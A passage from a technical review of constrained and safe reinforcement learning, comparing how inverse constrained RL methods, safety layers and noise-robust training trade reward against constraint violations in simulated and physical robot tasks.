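The main theorem bounds the average shortfall in return and the average excess cost over $K$ rounds of training. Both bounds include the window error, the error in estimating rewards and costs from data, and a training error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$. According to Zaccaria and colleagues, these are the first bounds to cover both reward and constraint violation for learning under partial observability. Because they apply to averages, the bounds do not cover the final policy or any single round, and rounds with costs below the budget can offset rounds above it.

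The required window can also be long. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\beta=0.5$, a window of 4 gives $\Delta_\ell=12.5$, although neither the discounted return nor the cost can exceed 10. A window of 10 reduces the error to about 0.2, but the number of possible windows grows exponentially with $\ell$. With five observations and four actions, there are already 800,000 full windows for $\ell=4$.

The paper's numerical example is a 7-by-7 grid in which an agent must reach a goal while limiting its visits to unsafe cells. The agent observes only whether its cell is safe, unsafe, at the edge, near a hazard, or the goal, so many cells look the same. In 10 per cent of steps, the sensor reports one of these five observations at random. The agent also moves in a random direction in 30 per cent of steps. The cost budget is 0.692.

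Zaccaria and colleagues first calculated three reference policies with a full model of the grid. The two policies with partial observations are approximate solutions.

| Reference policy | Expected discounted reward | Expected discounted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Partial observations, with the constraint | 3.426 | 0.684 |
| Partial observations, without the constraint | 3.898 | 1.302 |
| Full observations, with the constraint | 4.162 | 0.692 |

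In this grid, ignoring the constraint raises the reward by 0.47 but nearly doubles the cost, while seeing the exact state raises the reward by 0.74 and keeps the policy within budget. The constrained agent with partial observations is also more cautious. From some unsafe cells, it tends to move towards the edge of the grid instead of through the central corridor. The gain of 0.74 comes from more than removing sensor noise, because the fully observed agent can also tell apart cells that look identical to the other two agents.

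The learned policies did not reach the constrained reference. After 10,000 rounds, the policies trained with only the current observation had an average reward of 1.599 and exceeded the budget by 0.682. Extending the memory to a window of 4 raised the average reward to 3.329 and reduced the excess to 0.237, but the average cost was still about a third above the budget.

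## Simulation experiments that report both metrics

A simulator computes the exact state at every step, so it can count true violations without a sensor. Liu and colleagues relied on this in their 2022 benchmark, which compared four methods of inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) by violation rate and feasible reward. Newer methods have since outperformed those four, but the results still show how much the two metrics can diverge.

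### Seven tasks with limits that cost reward

Five of the benchmark's tasks limit a simulated robot's position. Half-Cheetah, Ant and Walker must not move backward past −3, and the cart in Biased Pendulum must not move left of −0.015. Swimmer must not move forward past 0.5. Each limit blocks the direction in which the robot can most easily earn reward.

The two highway tasks use recordings of German motorway traffic, which Liu and colleagues cut into 3,041 scenarios of fewer than 1,000 steps each. The agent drives one car while the others follow their recorded paths. It must reach its destination in time without colliding or leaving the road. One task limits its speed to 40 metres per second, and the other requires a gap of at least 20 metres to other cars.

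To choose the limits, Liu and colleagues trained two agents per task. One used plain PPO, which ignored the limit, and the other used PPO-Lagrangian, which received a cost for each step beyond it. They wanted limits that PPO would break for extra reward and that PPO-Lagrangian would respect at some loss of reward. If PPO had stayed within a limit anyway, the task could not have shown whether a method had learned to respect it. They rejected a speed limit of 35 metres per second because many scenarios began above it, so even PPO-Lagrangian had a high violation rate.

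### Expert data and the four methods

The experts were PPO-Lagrangian agents that knew the true limit. Liu and colleagues used only their violation-free episodes as demonstrations. These demonstrations were safe but not necessarily optimal, and on some of the easier tasks the learning agents outperformed the experts.

The learning agents received the reward and the demonstrations but not the limit. All four methods alternate between improving a policy and updating an estimate of what the experts avoid. Generative Adversarial Constraint Learning (GACL) trains a classifier to recognise permitted behaviour and adds the logarithm of its output to the reward, so actions that look forbidden bring a large penalty. Binary Classifier Constraint Learning (BC2L) also trains a classifier but uses it as the cost in a Lagrangian method. Maximum Entropy Constraint Learning (MECL) estimates the constraint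 that makes the demonstrations most likely for an agent that otherwise seeks reward. Variational Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning (VICRL) learns a distribution over possible constraints instead of a single estimate, which makes its policy more cautious.

Each method was trained five times on each robot task and three times on each highway task, with different random seeds. The number of test episodes is unclear, because the main results table lists 100 and the appendix tables list 50 for the same averages.

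### Results on the seven tasks

The table shows feasible reward, most likely counted up to the first violation, with the violation rate in brackets.

| Task | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 3,478 (0%) | 870 (47%) | 3,025 (40%) | 3,806 (0%) |
| Ant | 7,214 (0%) | 11,956 (0%) | 8,546 (0%) | 13,670 (2%) |
| Biased Pendulum | 0.85 (100%) | 5.73 (58%) | 1.02 (73%) | 6.64 (39%) |
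| Walker | 28 (0%) | 49 (0%) | 127 (19%) | 93 (7%) |
| Swimmer | 578 (42%) | 142 (84%) | 64 (88%) | 191 (59%) |
| Highway, speed | −19.1 (14%) | −0.3 (33%) | 1.0 (31%) | −0.9 (24%) |
| Highway, distance | −17.0 (19%) | 3.8 (33%) | 2.2 (41%) | 4.6 (31%) |

On the highway speed task, GACL has the lowest violation rate, 14 per cent, but also by far the lowest feasible reward, −19.1. Its car left the road much more often than the other methods' cars. VICRL's car broke the speed limit in 24 per cent of episodes and had a feasible reward of −0.9.

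Feasible reward can also be misleading. In Half-Cheetah, MECL's feasible reward of 3,025 was not far below GACL's 3,478, but MECL broke the limit in 40 per cent of episodes and GACL in none.

In the Ant environment, GACL, BC2L and MECL all have a violation rate of zero and differ only in reward, with BC2L earning the most. VICRL earned about 1,700 more than BC2L but violated the constraint in 2 per cent of episodes. Whether the extra reward justifies the violations depends on how much harm they do, which neither metric measures.

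GACL's penalty does not always make it too cautious. In Swimmer, it had the highest feasible reward and the lowest violation rate of the methods tested. Its feasible reward was 578, compared with 191 for VICRL, though it still broke the limit in 42 per cent of episodes, compared with 59 per cent for VICRL.

When Liu and colleagues applied the speed and distance limits together, feasible reward fell considerably but the violation rates hardly changed. The violation rates alone would not have shown the effect of the extra limit.

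An agent can also score well on both metrics without learning the right limit. In small grid worlds, where Liu and colleagues could map the learned constraints, BC2L, MECL and VICRL mostly matched the expert's behaviour, but the areas they treated as forbidden were usually larger than the real ones. This error is harmless as long as the best route avoids those areas anyway, but it could matter if the goal moved.

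### Demonstrations that break the limit

Liu and colleagues also trained the methods on their flawed demonstrations, in which random actions caused violations in 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the episodes. They still scored the resulting policies against the true limit.

In Half-Cheetah, the violation rate rose and feasible reward fell as the share of flawed demonstrations increased. GACL and BC2L were affected most. Both rely on a classifier that learns what is acceptable from expert demonstrations, so demonstrations that crossed the limit may have led it to classify the area beyond as acceptable. MECL was the most robust, although its performance also dropped sharply when 80 per cent of the demonstrations were flawed.

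The random actions probably made the experts worse at the task as well as less safe, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the violations from the effect of generally poorer demonstrations. One way to separate them would be to add random actions but discard every episode in which they caused a violation.

### Transition noise in the benchmark

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the robots' movement at each step, with a standard deviation of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. The methods generally tolerated the noise until it reached about 0.1. With moderate noise, MECL and BC2L sometimes had fewer violations than with less noise. Liu and colleagues attribute this to stricter learned constraints, which kept the robots further from the true limit.

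This is transition noise, not observation noise, because the policy still receives the robot's exact new position and can correct for the disturbance. A method that performs well here could still fail with a faulty sensor.

The same noise level also makes the constraint much harder to satisfy in some tasks than in others. If the noise acts directly on position, as the benchmark's formula implies, then at a noise level of 0.1 a Half-Cheetah at the start of the track is 30 standard deviations from its limit, while a pendulum cart at the origin is only 0.15 standard deviations from its limit. The noise alone would push the cart past its limit in a single step with a probability of about 44 per cent, before the policy could react.

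### An uncertainty-aware method

*Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Liu, 2024) introduces UAICRL, a method for such disturbances. It estimates the whole distribution of future costs instead of just the average, and limits the average of the worst outcomes (the conditional value at risk). It also generates artificial trajectories that resemble the recorded ones, to make the learned constraint more reliable in situations the data barely cover.

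They tested it on the benchmark's five robot tasks with four training runs each. The table shows their results for transition noise of 0.1, with feasible reward first and the violation rate in brackets. They call MECL "ICRL".

| Task | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL | UAICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 577 (29%) | 333 (69%) | 343 (67%) | 615 (57%) | 1,714 (7%) |
| Ant | 388 (29%) | 595 (31%) | 965 (52%) | 642 (37%) | 1,314 (42%) |
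| Walker | 56 (0%) | 222 (0%) | 167 (0%) | 92 (0%) | 400 (0%) |
| Swimmer | 65 (92%) | 92 (89%) | 91 (90%) | 106 (88%) | 177 (86%) |
| Biased Pendulum | 0.06 (87%) | 0.16 (91%) | 0.14 (93%) | 0.14 (91%) | 0.26 (52%) |

UAICRL had the highest feasible reward in every task, but its violation rate was clearly lower only in Half-Cheetah and Biased Pendulum. In Ant, it had a higher violation rate than GACL, BC2L or VICRL.

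The settings may explain part of this pattern. In Half-Cheetah and Biased Pendulum, UAICRL limited the average cost of the worst 25 per cent of outcomes. In the other three tasks, it limited the average cost of the worst 95 per cent (by the paper's definition), which is almost the same as the ordinary average. It was therefore much more cautious in the two tasks where it prevented the most violations.

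In Swimmer, Xu and Liu also trained agents that knew the true limit, and noise still made it hard for them to move safely. The violation rates of 86 to 92 per cent may therefore be due more to the difficulty of controlling the robot than to the difficulty of inferring constraints.

The older methods scored far worse than in the original benchmark. In the original Half-Cheetah task without noise, VICRL had a feasible reward of 3,806 and no violations, compared with a reward of 615 and a violation rate of 57 per cent here. Noise is only one possible cause, because Xu and Liu also deliberately limited the number of demonstrations.

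All five methods were also tested in three grid worlds where a random move replaced the agent's chosen move in 0.1 or 1 per cent of steps. In 6 of the 15 combinations of method and grid, the violation rate was lower at the higher noise level. In one grid, GACL's rate fell from 67 to 43 per cent.

Xu and Liu suggest that stronger noise is easier to detect, so the estimated costs spread out more and the agent becomes more careful. This could explain the result for UAICRL but not for GACL, which does not estimate a distribution of costs. The random moves are too rare to account for most of the violations. On a route of ten moves, the chance of at least one random move is about 10 per cent at the higher noise level and 1 per cent at the lower. Differences between training runs could explain some of the reversals.

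In the highway simulation, Xu and Liu added the noise to the agent's driving commands instead. GACL again had the fewest violations but earned too little reward to be useful. UAICRL earned the most reward and kept its violation rate low.

### Moving a learned limit to a new environment

The benchmark tests each agent in the environment where it learned the limit. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the environment changes. It compares learning a separate cost function with learning a correction to the reward. The second method is simpler because the agent can then use ordinary reinforcement learning.

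Suppose a route through a dangerous spot earns 2 points and a safe route earns 1. Experts take the safe route, so the agent learns a correction of −1.5 for the dangerous spot, which reduces that route's total to 0.5. In a new environment, the dangerous route earns 2.5 and the safe one 0.5. The same correction reduces the dangerous route's total to 1, so the agent takes it. A cost function with a budget of zero would rule out the dangerous route whatever its reward.

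The reward correction is easier to learn than the cost function. In the theoretical bounds that Yue and colleagues derive, the cost function needs $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times as many samples, which is 100 times as many for $\gamma=0.9$. In their experiments with four grid worlds, the reward correction also converged faster in the original grids.

They then raised the share of random moves from 5 to 10 per cent and increased the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15. The policies with a transferred correction had costs above zero, while those with a transferred cost function reached zero cost and earned as much as the expert. This safety guarantee requires a budget of zero and covers only states forbidden in both environments. With a larger budget, extra reward still cannot offset the cost, but changes in how the agent moves can make the policy unsafe.

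### Human demonstrations and harder tasks

Papadopoulos and Vouros tested ICRL methods on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks with 40 human demonstrations each. Their own method, SafeQIL, lowers the estimated value of actions in states unlike those in the demonstrations, but still rewards the agent for returning to familiar states. It does not infer an explicit constraint.

The table gives mean reward per episode, with mean cost in brackets. SAC is Soft Actor-Critic trained without any constraint.

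| Task | SAC | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 27.5 (49) | 21.9 (63) | 5.3 (34) | 11.4 (0) |
| Circle within boundaries | 58.8 (392) | 26.3 (5) | 27.1 (29) | 24.3 (0) |
| Press buttons with a car | 19.5 (299) | −14.1 (35) | −3.8 (70) | 14.1 (0) |
| Push an object with a car | 1.5 (245) | −9.1 (56) | −0.6 (57) | 7.5 (0) |

VICRL did well in the circling task, where the only constraint is a boundary, much like the position limits in the 2022 benchmark. It had a higher cost than unconstrained SAC among obstacles. But VICRL builds on PPO, and unconstrained PPO with the same settings had a cost of 57, so the learned constraint had little effect on cost. In the button task, VICRL had half the cost of SafeQIL but lost far more reward.

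The human demonstrators had no violations in any task, and no learned policy matched that. Papadopoulos and Vouros searched for the best VICRL settings only in the obstacle task and then adjusted one parameter for each of the other tasks, so more tuning might improve its results. They also trained each method only three times, and SafeQIL's cost in the button task varied by 73 between runs, more than its average of 70.

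### Violations hidden by averages

When the limit is known, a study can measure how well an agent obeys it without also testing how well the agent infers it. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) does this in Craftax, a survival game in which agents gather resources and fight or avoid creatures. One of the study's rules forbids killing harmless creatures, which are an easy source of food.

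An agent without the rule had a mean return of 37.1 and killed a creature the rule protected in 95 per cent of episodes. Agents that almost never did so had returns of about 31 to 32. Obeying the rule therefore reduced return by about 16 per cent, whichever training method enforced it.

Singh and colleagues compared fixed penalties, a range of weights on violations, a Lagrangian method and a rule that judges each episode separately. That rule counts return only while the episode stays within its own violation budget, so a clean episode cannot make up for a bad one. On a plot of mean return against mean violations, all four methods lay on the same curve. They had expected this, because the right penalty weight can reach any point on that curve.

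The table compares three agents with similar returns, each tested on about 2,400 episodes. They differed in how their violations were spread across episodes.

| Training method | Mean return | Episodes with a violation | Episodes with more than one | Mean violations in worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one in each episode | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average budget of 0.5 | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
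| Fixed weight on violations | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The Lagrangian agent had a violation in fewer episodes, so it would look safer by the usual violation rate. But the agent with a budget in each episode was less likely to commit a second violation. Which agent is safer depends on whether the first violation does the damage or harm builds up with each one.

The agent with a budget in each episode also observes how many violations it has already committed. To check whether this information explained the result, Singh and colleagues gave it to agents with fixed weights. Those agents' worst episodes did not improve, which suggests that the training objective caused the difference.

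The gap was larger under a second rule, which limits how much wood the agent may harvest. At a mean return of about 34.5, the agent with a per-episode budget had more than one violation in 10 per cent of episodes, and the Lagrangian agent did so in 55 per cent. Each method had only three runs, and one training run failed in this part of the study.

A third rule, against attacking distant enemies, provided little evidence about the trade-off because the unconstrained agent broke it in only about 14 of every million steps.

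### Which limits conflict with reward

Some limits conflict with reward more than others. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares the reward of a simulated Ant robot with the share of time steps in which it broke limits on speed, tilt and hip velocity. Across seven training methods, the correlation ranged from 0.33 to 0.81 for speed, from 0.16 to 0.52 for hip velocity, and from −0.27 to 0.22 for tilt.

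Faster robots earn more reward, so it is hard to enforce the speed limit without losing reward. Tilting does not consistently increase reward. For SAC, reward had a correlation of 0.33 with breaking the speed limit, 0.31 with breaking the hip velocity limit and −0.27 with breaking the tilt limit. Its correlation with breaking at least one of the three was −0.02, so the combined figure does not show the conflict between reward and the speed and hip velocity limits.

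These correlations pair rewards and violations from different stages of training. An agent that is learning to run gains both speed and reward, so the correlations do not measure how much reward a trained agent would lose by slowing down. SAC also broke the speed limit in only 0.1 per cent of steps on average, which leaves little variation to correlate.

The study also compares violation rates at similar levels of reward. One method withheld a learned bonus whenever the robot broke a limit or left the range of the demonstrations. At returns between 500 and 1,000, the robot broke at least one limit in 19 per cent of steps with this method and 81 per cent with SAC. At returns between 2,500 and 3,500, the figures were 64 and 79 per cent, so most of the method's apparent safety advantage had disappeared.

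In a version of the task that rewards the robot only for passing checkpoints, the same kind of rule reduced violations from 88 to 2 per cent of steps. Return fell from 2.89 to 0.20 because the robot barely moved. These runs stopped about halfway through the planned training, so later behaviour could differ.

### What exact states can and cannot show

In simulation, researchers have access to the exact state, which lets them find out why a policy fails. Xu and Liu gave their agents the true limit and found that Swimmer remained difficult. With a physical robot, they would also have had to rule out a faulty sensor as the cause.

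Even in a simulator, the number of violations recorded depends on how the program counts them. Craftax has built-in flags for killing creatures, but each flag registers only the first kill of its type in an episode. Singh and colleagues instead compared the creatures' states before and after every step to count repeated kills. Their counter can still miss a kill if a new creature takes the dead one's place in memory within the same step.

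None of these experiments added errors to the policy's observations. They show how agents behave with flawed demonstrations, random disturbances and changed environments, but not how many more violations a noisy sensor would cause or whether the same methods would still perform best. A simulator can test both by giving the policy noisy readings and counting violations from the exact state.

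## Experiments with noisy observations, in simulation and on robots

Experiments with noisy observations count violations from the exact state in simulation and from instrument readings on physical robots. If the noise is present only during testing, the experiment shows how a policy performs under noise it was not trained on. If the noise is also present during training, the policy can learn to keep a larger safety margin.

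### Random and worst-case errors in six tasks

In 2022, Liu, Guo and colleagues tested how observation errors affect policies that are safe without them. They used PPO-Lagrangian to train a simulated car, drone and Ant on two tasks. In the Run task, the robot earns reward for covering distance. Each step adds 1 to the cost if the robot is outside two side boundaries and 1 if it is above a speed limit. In the Circle task, the robot earns reward for following a circle that lies partly outside a permitted zone. Each step outside the zone adds 1 to the cost. The cost limit was 5 per episode, and episodes lasted 100 to 300 steps.

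The errors affected only the policy's observations, and the cost depended on the true state. Each number in the observation could be wrong by up to 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the Ant. Random errors were uniform within that range. For the worst-case tests, an adversary chose errors within the same limits to raise either the cost or the return. Each policy had five training runs, with 50 test episodes per run.

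The table shows policies that met errors only in testing. It gives the mean return, with the mean cost in brackets.

| Task | No errors | Random errors | Errors chosen to raise return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 (0.2) | 553 (16.7) | 625 (184.1) |
| Drone-Run | 346 (0.0) | 347 (20.5) | 359 (78.8) |
| Ant-Run | 703 (1.3) | 700 (2.2) | 714 (120.7) |
| Car-Circle | 447 (1.3) | 404 (29.6) | 296 (89.2) |
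| Drone-Circle | 707 (4.6) | 659 (14.3) | 122 (20.0) |
| Ant-Circle | 187 (4.5) | 184 (4.9) | 232 (80.6) |

Random errors pushed four of the six policies over budget, including those for Car-Run and Drone-Run, where the return changed by less than 2 per cent. The errors made little difference to the Ant in either task.

The study reports costs, not violation rates, but its standard deviations put limits on the rates. If an episode's cost is never negative and has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, then

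$$V_{\text{episode}}\;\ge\;\frac{m^2}{m^2+s^2}.$$

In Car-Run with random errors, the mean cost was 16.66 and the standard deviation was 6.16. If the standard deviation was computed over all 250 test episodes, at least 88 per cent of them contained a violation. Without errors, the mean cost was 0.16. Every episode with a violation has a cost of at least 1, so at most 16 per cent of episodes contained one.

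Feasible reward would also have shown the change. The car's return hardly varied between episodes, so these limits on the violation rate give limits on $F_{\text{zero}}$, the version that counts the return of violating episodes as zero. $F_{\text{zero}}$ fell from at least 470 without errors to at most about 70 with random errors, while the ordinary return fell only from 561 to 553.

### When return gives no warning

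The worst-case errors were far more damaging. In Car-Run, errors chosen to raise the return increased it by only 11 per cent, but they increased the cost from 0.16 to 184 in episodes of 200 steps. If all of that cost came from speeding, the car was over the limit in 92 per cent of steps. A car that cruises just below the limit has no cost, but a slight increase in speed can put it over the limit in almost every step.

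Theory predicts that errors which raise an optimal policy's return also make it unsafe. Liu, Guo and colleagues argue that this is dangerous in practice because operators can easily monitor speed or progress towards a goal, whereas a safety signal such as a collision may appear only after the harm is done. In Car-Run, an operator watching the car's return would have seen it improve.

This does not hold for every task. Errors chosen to raise the return lowered it by 34 per cent in Car-Circle and by 83 per cent in Drone-Circle, and an operator would have noticed both drops. The adversary relies on learned estimates of future reward and cost, which can be wrong. In Drone-Circle, a simpler adversary that tried only to change the drone's actions as much as possible caused a cost of 42, about twice as much as the two adversaries that targeted return or cost. The figures for "worst-case" errors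 are therefore the worst that these adversaries found, and a better adversary might cause more violations.

A lower return does not necessarily mean more constraint violations either. When the adversary chose errors to lower the return in Ant-Run, the return fell from 703 to 498 and the cost from 1.3 to 0.03. The errors slowed the Ant, so it seldom broke the speed limit.

In Car-Run, errors chosen to raise the cost took three other safe learning algorithms over budget, as well as PPO-Lagrangian, although the size of the effect varied. One of the three, CVPO, had a cost of 23 under these errors, against 184 for PPO-Lagrangian. CVPO also drove more slowly than PPO-Lagrangian without errors, with a return of 530 against 561.

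### Training with corrupted observations

Liu, Guo and colleagues then trained policies with errors present. The table compares four kinds of training in Car-Run, with the cost in brackets. The third leaves the observations intact while the car drives, but penalises the policy for acting differently on a corrupted version of the same observation.

| Training | No errors in testing | Random errors | Errors chosen to raise cost |
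|---|---|---|---|
| Without errors | 561 (0.2) | 553 (16.7) | 625 (184.0) |
| With random errors | 557 (0.0) | 556 (1.0) | 584 (183.8) |
| Penalty for reacting to errors | 552 (0.0) | 540 (0.0) | 568 (3.3) |
| With errors chosen to raise cost | 506 (0.0) | 501 (0.0) | 553 (0.0) |

Training with random errors gave no protection against worst-case errors, and the cost stayed at 184. Under random errors, however, the trained policies stayed within budget on five of the six tasks, all but Drone-Circle, with almost no loss of return. This may be the more relevant result for a robot whose sensors have ordinary random faults. But the errors in testing had the same size and distribution as those in training, so the experiment doesn't show how the policies would perform with a sensor twice as noisy as expected.

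Training on random errors can even make a policy more vulnerable to other errors. In Car-Circle, the adversary that tried to change the car's actions caused a cost of 5 with the standard policy and 104 with the policy trained this way.

Training against the worst-case errors kept the car's cost near zero in Car-Run but lowered its error-free return from 561 to about 506. When the adversary interfered, the return rose to 553, still below the 561 that the standard car earned without errors. The car seems to have learned to drive slowly enough that the extra speed did not take it over the limit.

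In the other tasks, this protection was less complete and reduced return more. Error-free return fell by between 10 per cent in Car-Run and 56 per cent in Drone-Circle. When errors were chosen to raise the return, policies trained against errors chosen to raise the cost exceeded the budget in five of the six tasks. Their costs in those five tasks were between 5 and 13, compared with 20 to 121 for the standard policies.

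Penalising the policy for reacting to errors gave the best compromise in Car-Run, where the car stayed within budget and lost less than 2 per cent of its error-free return. This fits the theoretical bound, in which noise does less harm to smoother policies. But with the same training, the car in Car-Circle had a cost of 91 under errors chosen to raise the cost, and the Ant in Ant-Circle learned almost nothing.

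Later experiments have confirmed that altered observations can cause many violations. In the drone simulation by Fan and colleagues, for example, the per-step violation rate almost tripled as they made the alterations larger.

### Errors that persist over time

The random errors in these tests were independent from one step to the next. Real sensor errors often last longer, for instance when a lens is dirty or a gyroscope drifts, and lasting errors are harder to filter out. Averaging four readings halves the typical error if the errors are independent, but reduces it by only about 6 per cent if successive errors have a correlation of 0.9.

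Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with such errors in every component of the observation. The error at step $t$ was

$$z_t=\alpha z_{t-1}+\epsilon_t,$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 and $\alpha$ sets how much of the previous error remains. The noise was present throughout training. The study covered 16 combinations of task and algorithm, with ten runs each.

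In 13 of the 16 combinations, the final return was significantly lower with $\alpha=0.9$ than in the clean baseline. The worst case was Soft Actor-Critic in HalfCheetah, where the return fell from 8,920 to −42. Soft Actor-Critic's return also fell from 4,244 to 318 in Walker2d, and PPO's fell from 500 to 53 in CartPole.

These drops cannot all be attributed to correlation because, as Mysore points out, a higher $\alpha$ also makes the noise stronger overall. At $\alpha=0.9$ its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{1-0.81}$, or about 2.3, compared with 1 at $\alpha=0$. Separating the two effects would require noise of equal strength at every $\alpha$, which the study leaves to future work.

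The baseline is also in doubt, because the paper describes $\alpha=0$ as clean, but its formula would still leave independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. CartPole ends when the pole leans by about 0.2 radians, so an agent whose angle readings were typically wrong by a radian could hardly have reached the perfect score of 500. The baseline therefore probably had no noise. If so, the experiment compares no noise with strong, persistent noise, and it is unknown how much of the loss is due to persistence.

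None of the tasks had a constraint. The "Markov violation" in the title means that past observations help predict the next one, not that the agent broke a limit. We can also infer little about safety from the fall in return, because a HalfCheetah with a return of −42 might stay near its starting point and never reach a forbidden region, or it might move backwards into one.

A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that memory can help. When Mysore hid the two velocities in CartPole, an agent that saw only the current observation scored 43. An agent that also saw the two previous observations scored 500, the same as with full information. The test removed information instead of adding noise, so it does not show that two past observations would be enough to handle persistent errors.

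Detecting such errors before they do harm would also be useful, and Mysore proposes a score for this. In the test of the score, noise was added to the recorded data only after the run, so it could not affect what the agents did. The score rose with the correlation of the noise in seven of the 16 combinations but fell in eight, so a low score is weak evidence that a sensor's errors are independent.

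### A safety layer under slight sensor noise

Unlike Mysore's study, Goodall's 2026 study reports both safety and return under observation noise. He tested his safety layer, which relies on a backup controller, on ten simulated tasks with five runs each. He added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the observations in both training and testing, while safety depended on the true state.

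The table shows four of the tasks. The figures are the mean return at the end of training, with the violation rate in brackets.

| Task | Safety layer | Constrained Policy Optimization | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole with a movement target | 30.7 (0%) | 152.0 (2%) | 171.0 (19%) |
| Obstacle avoidance, second version | 22.9 (0%) | 15.3 (6%) | 34.2 (100%) |
| Road with a speed limit | 23.0 (0%) | 22.9 (3%) | 22.9 (100%) |
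| Hopper | 1,000 (0%) | 1,005 (2%) | 624 (100%) |

With the layer, the final violation rate was zero in all ten tasks, although some violations occurred early in training, before the layer's model of the machine was accurate. In the cart-pole task, however, the return with the layer was about 80 per cent lower than that of the two algorithms without it. In Hopper, the layer intervened at every step, and the robot was safe only because it never attempted the task. It collected its 1,000 points for staying upright and none for hopping forwards.

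In most of these tasks, the noise is tiny compared with the limits. The cart-pole's angle limit, for example, is about 200 times the standard deviation of the noise. The road task is a harder test because its speed limit is 0.01, only ten times the standard deviation. The layer's safety check leaves a margin of about four standard deviations, so it intervenes once the measured speed exceeds roughly 0.006.

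That margin must slow the vehicle down considerably, but without lowering its return. The vehicle earns 3 points for covering the distance to the goal and 20 for arriving, however long it takes within the 200 steps allowed. At the speed limit it would need only 30 steps, so it can drive at half that speed and still earn all 23 points. The task can therefore be used to test whether a method breaks the speed limit, but not to measure how much performance the method gives up to stay under it.

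Goodall used a single noise level, so the results don't show how many violations the noise caused or at what level the layer would fail. He also compared the layer with two earlier safety layers, which also had no violations. Those layers need an exact, deterministic model of the machine, so he ran them without noise or disturbances. Their results show what is possible under these easier conditions, but can't be used to compare robustness to noise.

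### A contest that combined sensor faults with limits

*A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest designed to resemble work with real robots. Teams programmed a simulated seven-joint robot arm to play air hockey. They could use an ideal simulator freely, but the organisers judged them in a modified one with missing observations, tracking failures, outside disturbances and an inaccurate model of the robot. Each team could test its program there once a day and download the resulting data.

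The organisers scored performance and safety separately. In the qualifying round, performance was the average success rate in hitting, defending and positioning the puck. For safety, they added penalty points over 1,000 episodes of up to 500 steps:

| Limit broken in an episode | Penalty points |
|---|---|
| Position of the hand | 3 |
| Position of a joint | 2 |
| Speed of a joint | 1 |
| Computing time | 0.5 to 2 |

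A program counted as deployable if it had at most 500 points in total. Each kind of violation adds its points once per episode, so the total is a sum of per-episode violation rates, weighted by kind of violation, unlike an ordinary violation rate. But the threshold is generous for a label that suggests readiness for a real robot. A program that moved the hand out of bounds in 16 per cent of episodes and broke no other limit would have 480 points and still be deployable.

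The joint limits applied to the positions and speeds that the program commanded, not to the ones the arm reached. Those commands are known exactly, so a noisy sensor cannot trigger a false alarm. However, if the arm overshoots a permitted command, the joint can exceed its limit without penalty.

Programs that learned safety only through penalties could obey the limits in familiar situations but fail badly in unfamiliar ones. Teams that added conventional engineering, such as calculating the joint angles for a given hand position, complied better. The contest changed several things at once, so we cannot tell how much of the difficulty came from missing observations and how much from the inaccurate robot model.

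The three best teams then played on physical robots. The organisers had to add another safety layer and retune the programs, and every team performed considerably worse than in simulation. Because this stage needed so much help, only the simulated games counted towards the result. The extra layer also makes it harder to compare safety between the two stages, since it could block a dangerous command that would have counted as a violation in the simulator.

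### Learning on a physical robot

Günster (2024), in *Handling Long-Term Constraints And Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, notes that algorithms without prior knowledge of the robot need countless unsafe trials to learn safety, which is feasible only in simulation. Algorithms that use a model of the robot can avoid most of those trials, but he adds that the people who write constraints for these algorithms often neglect sensor noise.

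*Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) presents a method of the second kind, called ATACOM. It converts each action the policy chooses into a movement that stays within the limits, and pulls the robot back if it drifts past a limit. The study demonstrates the method on a physical robot that plays air hockey.

The paper's theory shows how far the robot's safety depends on the model. With a perfect model, the robot never leaves the permitted region. If model errors and outside disturbances change the robot's motion by at most $\omega$, the guarantee weakens, and the robot may exceed a limit by up to

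$$\eta_c=\frac{\eta_J\,\omega}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull back towards the permitted region and $\eta_J$ is how quickly the constraint value can change as the robot moves. For a limit on distance, $\eta_J$ is 1. A disturbance of 0.05 metres per second and a pull of 5 per second would then allow the robot to go 1 centimetre too far.

A stronger pull reduces this error but cannot correct a faulty position reading. A record from the same sensor would not reveal the mistake, so evidence that such a robot stayed within its limits is more convincing if it comes from a separate instrument, such as an external camera system.

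Noise has a larger effect when the limit involves something the robot does not control, such as the distance to a person. ATACOM then needs the person's speed, which it can estimate from two successive position readings. At 50 readings per second, independent position errors of 1 millimetre cause a typical speed error of about 7 centimetres per second. The paper's alternative is a state observer, a filter that combines readings over time. It can reduce the noise but may react later when the person moves suddenly.

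### From a noisy simulator to a real robot

The safer way to use hardware is to train in simulation and transfer the finished policy. Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, did this to teach a six-legged Sony robot with wheels on its feet to stand up. They wrote the whole task as constraints, with no separate reward. The robot had to reach an upright pose without falling, touching the floor with its body or swinging a hip joint faster than 2 radians per second.

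They added Gaussian noise to everything the policy observed during training. For the joint angles, the noise had a variance of 0.005, or a standard deviation of about 4 degrees. They did not compare this policy with one trained without noise, so the effect of the noise on safety is unknown.

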